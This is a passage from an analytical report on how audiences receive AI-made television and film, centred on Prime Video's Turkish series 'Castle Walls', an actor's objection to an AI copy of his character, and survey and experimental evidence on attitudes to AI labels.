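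This shows that Indian viewers argued about AI too, but it isn't evidence of a real swing in opinion, because one website's impression of social media can easily change in eight days. The outlet compared the criticism to the reception of *Adipurush* and *Kalki 2898 AD*, two earlier films whose treatment of the epics had upset people, so some of the anger may have been about religion and tradition rather than AI.

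### *Castle Walls*

Prime Video released *Castle Walls*, a historical drama about the mountain fortress of Alamut, on 12 August 2026. The series has two 15-minute episodes. It was made by AI Yapım, a subsidiary of Ay Yapım, the Turkish company behind several Emmy-winning dramas.

In the producer's announcement, carried by TodoTV News (2026), AI Yapım claimed that *Castle Walls* was the first "long-form" series made entirely with AI to open worldwide, including in the United States, on one of the big international streaming services. The claim depends on all those conditions, because *Mahabharat* came out ten months earlier and the Turkish state channel TRT Avaz began showing an AI-made animated series, *Game Hunters*, in December 2025. Half an hour of television is also short for a "long-form" series. Variety's *AI-Generated Turkish Series ‘Castle Walls’ Launches on Prime Video* (2026) reported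 only that the show was "being touted" as a first.

AI generated the video, but people did much of the other work. According to GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore*, two experienced television writers led the creative team, artists drew the characters and locations by hand before any AI work began, and human voice artists dubbed every language. GamesBeat also reports that the acting was not AI-generated, but it does not explain how human acting was transferred to the generated faces and may mean only the voice acting.

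The crew built the first episode shot by shot with inpainting, in which an artist marks part of a picture and a model fills it in. They made the second with much newer tools, after what GamesBeat describes as about two years of AI development. The series is therefore weak evidence that AI speeds up production, although a studio starting today would use only the newer method.

Ay Yapım promotes the series as cleanly sourced. It trained its own video model, AYDNA, only on programmes it holds the rights to. But *Сериал "Стены замка" стал первым ИИ-проектом на крупном стриминге* (Кондратьева, 2026), citing Variety, reports that the crew also used ChatGPT, Midjourney, Runway, Veo and Kling. The claim about training data therefore covers only one of the tools, and Disney, Universal and Warner are suing Midjourney, another of them.

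Mammadov (2025), in *Turkish AI-generated animated series "Game Hunters" debuts on TRT Avaz*, reported that the makers of *Game Hunters* generated 60,000 seconds of video to get 3,900 seconds on screen, keeping about one second in fifteen. Amazon has not given a comparable figure for its own animation. Discarding that much hand-drawn animation would be ruinously expensive, but it may be affordable when a computer draws the frames. People still had to look through nearly 17 hours of video to select the 65 minutes used.

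Neither Amazon nor Ay Yapım appears to have published viewing figures for *Castle Walls*. Barmack regards its release as a turning point because a major streaming service has now put AI-made entertainment in front of a mass audience. The release shows that Amazon is willing to carry such a series, but it is little evidence of a large audience, since Prime Video has thousands of titles that hardly anyone watches.

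### The dispute over the *Çukur* film

Maslak (2026) reported on 10 October, in *Çukur dizisi hayranlarına müjde! Vartolu Sadettin geri dönüyor!*, that Amazon's Prime Video had since acquired the worldwide rights to another AI production from the same company, a film about Vartolu and his childhood. Vartolu, played by Erkan Kolçak Köstendil, was one of the best-loved characters in *Çukur* ("The Pit"), one of Ay Yapım's most successful crime series.

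The trailer premiered at the Istanbul edition of the World AI Film Festival in November. Anadolu Ajansı's *WAiFF İstanbul'da yapay zeka destekli ödül alan filmler*, based on a statement from Ay Yapım, gives the film's title as *Vartolu Geri Döndü* ("Vartolu Is Back") and says it will reach Prime Video soon. The trailer got a friendly reception at the festival, as expected, since AI Yapım was the host. The head of cinema at Turkey's culture ministry gave an opening speech and sat on the jury, alongside people from Google and Prime Video.

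Köstendil, by contrast, shared the AI version of his character and publicly objected to it, according to TGRT Haber's *Erkan Kolçak Köstendil Ay Yapım'ın yapay zeka karakterine tepki gösterdi!* (2026). By 15 November the actors' union had also taken action. Yasemin's *Habersiz yapay zeka kopyası kriz çıkardı* (2026) and Yeni Akit's *Erkan Kolçak Köstendil o görüntülere tepki gösterdi! Sendika harekete geçti!* (2026) both describe the film's digital copy of him as unauthorised. It isn't clear whether his contract for the original series let the company make one.

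This dispute resembles the one over the cupcake, but it concerns an actor's face rather than a drawing. Ay Yapım may well own Vartolu and every episode he appeared in, but that doesn't mean the actor has consented to new scenes generated with his likeness. The dispute also counts against the panel's view of the world, because Turkey has an enthusiastic studio and a supportive ministry, yet its actors object to the same thing that Hollywood's actors went on strike over in 2023.

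Ay Yapım chose a well-loved character for its first AI film, which should bring in an audience but also gives viewers an original to compare it with. The faces in *Castle Walls* had no originals for viewers to compare them with.

The AI-made Turkish documentary *Post Truth* won the audience award at FrontDoc and a jury prize for best art feature at the Asolo Art Film Festival in Italy, according to Business Doc Europe's *Post Truth*. But people who choose a documentary at a festival differ considerably from people looking for something to watch on an ordinary evening, and artificial images suit the subject the film's title suggests.

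### What surveys say by country and age

Surveys support part of the panel's claim. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that in an Ipsos survey published in 2022, 71% of respondents in India agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States. Respondents in China were the most positive.

Ipsos surveyed about 19,500 adults online in 28 countries. In India, online surveys reach mostly people who are more urban, educated and affluent than average, so the 71% figure probably overstates the country's enthusiasm. The survey also predates ChatGPT, when respondents asked about AI products would have thought of map apps or voice assistants rather than television series. People who welcome AI for detecting credit card fraud may not want it used to make cartoons.

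Good evidence on public attitudes to AI in general is scarcer outside the West. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, focuses on North America and Europe and warns against applying its findings elsewhere.

Litman writes that in the United States, members of Generation Z, born from the late 1990s to about 2012, use generative AI heavily but trust AI less than any other age group does, 14 points below millennials. He also cites an April Gallup survey in which their excitement about AI had fallen to 22%, a drop he gives as "14%" in a year, presumably meaning percentage points. Litman doesn't give the sample sizes or the exact questions, and his figures concern AI in general.

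Still, they count against Chuang's theory that young Americans oppose AI because they don't understand it, since the same group uses AI heavily and distrusts it. Litman links the distrust partly to the job market. In a Gallup poll, 43% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said it was a good time to find a job, down from 75% in 2022. If Litman is right, students who boo a speech about AI might still enjoy an AI-made cartoon.

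None of these surveys included a question about whether people would watch an AI-made series. The answers would depend heavily on the wording. Both "Would you watch a show made by AI?" and "Would you watch a show whose artists used AI tools?" could describe *Castle Walls*, but the first suggests that no people were involved, while the second sounds harmless.

### What a label does

In a 2023 experiment, the psychologist Lucas Bellaiche and his colleagues tested whether people rate art lower when they are told AI made it. They showed people AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". On average, people gave the paintings with the human label higher ratings for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, the quality of the paintings can't explain the difference. A second study found the same.

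The result suggests that some viewers would rate *Cupcake & Friends* lower because of its AI label, even if they couldn't see anything wrong with it. But people look at a painting for only a few seconds. A series also has jokes, voices and a plot, and by the third episode a viewer may have forgotten how the crew made it. No one appears to have published a similar experiment in which one group watches a whole television episode with an AI label and another watches it without.

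Studios already know that it matters whether a show is labeled as AI-made. Barmack describes AI as entering Hollywood through two doors. *Castle Walls* came through the front door, with AI as a selling point. Netflix, which bought Ben Affleck's AI company, is using the back door, where AI helps with production largely out of sight. When viewers don't know that AI helped make a scene, their lack of objection suggests that the images were good enough, but it doesn't show that they accept AI.

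Some audiences like the AI label. Rao told the panel that a K-pop company in South Korea was building an AI star and that fans were invested in the process. The company lets its keenest fans help create the star, who can chat with each of them. This gives a little support to Schrader's forecast of AI stars, but Rao said the approach was "not about broad reach", and fans can't chat with a film character as they can with this star.

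### Why polls, protests and viewing figures disagree

Suppose a streaming service has 100 million subscribers, and 60% of them say in a survey that they dislike AI-made series. The service releases one, 3 million subscribers watch it, and 50,000 people complain online. A newspaper could truthfully report that most subscribers dislike AI-made series, that the show caused an outcry, or that millions watched it.

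These figures are invented, but the three measures do cover different groups of people. The survey covers subscribers in general, the complaints come only from people who care enough to post, and the viewing figures include people who watched to see how bad the show was.

People also answer a general question differently from how they choose a programme. A survey prompts them to think about AI, but on a Friday night they are thinking about whether the show looks funny, and they may not read how it was made. Their survey answers can still be true, just as many people dislike how factory farms treat chickens and still buy cheap eggs.

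Amazon may need only a modest audience for its AI series. If an AI series costs a fifth as much as a conventional one, it can break even with roughly a fifth of the viewers, so a studio could make money from shows that most of its subscribers dislike or ignore. But people could come to think of the whole service as full of cheap AI programmes. First-day viewing figures would not show that damage, which would appear months later, when subscribers decide whether to renew.

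Small protests can also have a large effect if they reach the people a studio needs. Amazon lost *Punky Duck* when one man left, so the complaints about the show didn't have to change the minds of millions of viewers.

### Children and their parents

The fund's series seem to be for children, and there is almost no evidence of how children react to AI-made series. No researcher appears to have published a survey of parents' views or an experiment on children's responses. Studies of adults are a poor substitute, because a four-year-old can't read an AI label and probably wouldn't care about it, but may well notice if a character's face changes halfway through a song.

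Parents decide what young children may watch, and they could object to an AI-made series for reasons unrelated to how it looks, such as the number of episodes a studio can now produce or a general distrust of AI around children. They might also never find out that a series was made with AI. Many children already follow the star of *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, and a parent who puts it on for that reason may not check how it was made.

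Viewing figures are especially hard to interpret here because small children watch the same episode repeatedly. A thousand views might come from a thousand families who tried the show once and gave up, or from fifty families whose children each watched it twenty times.
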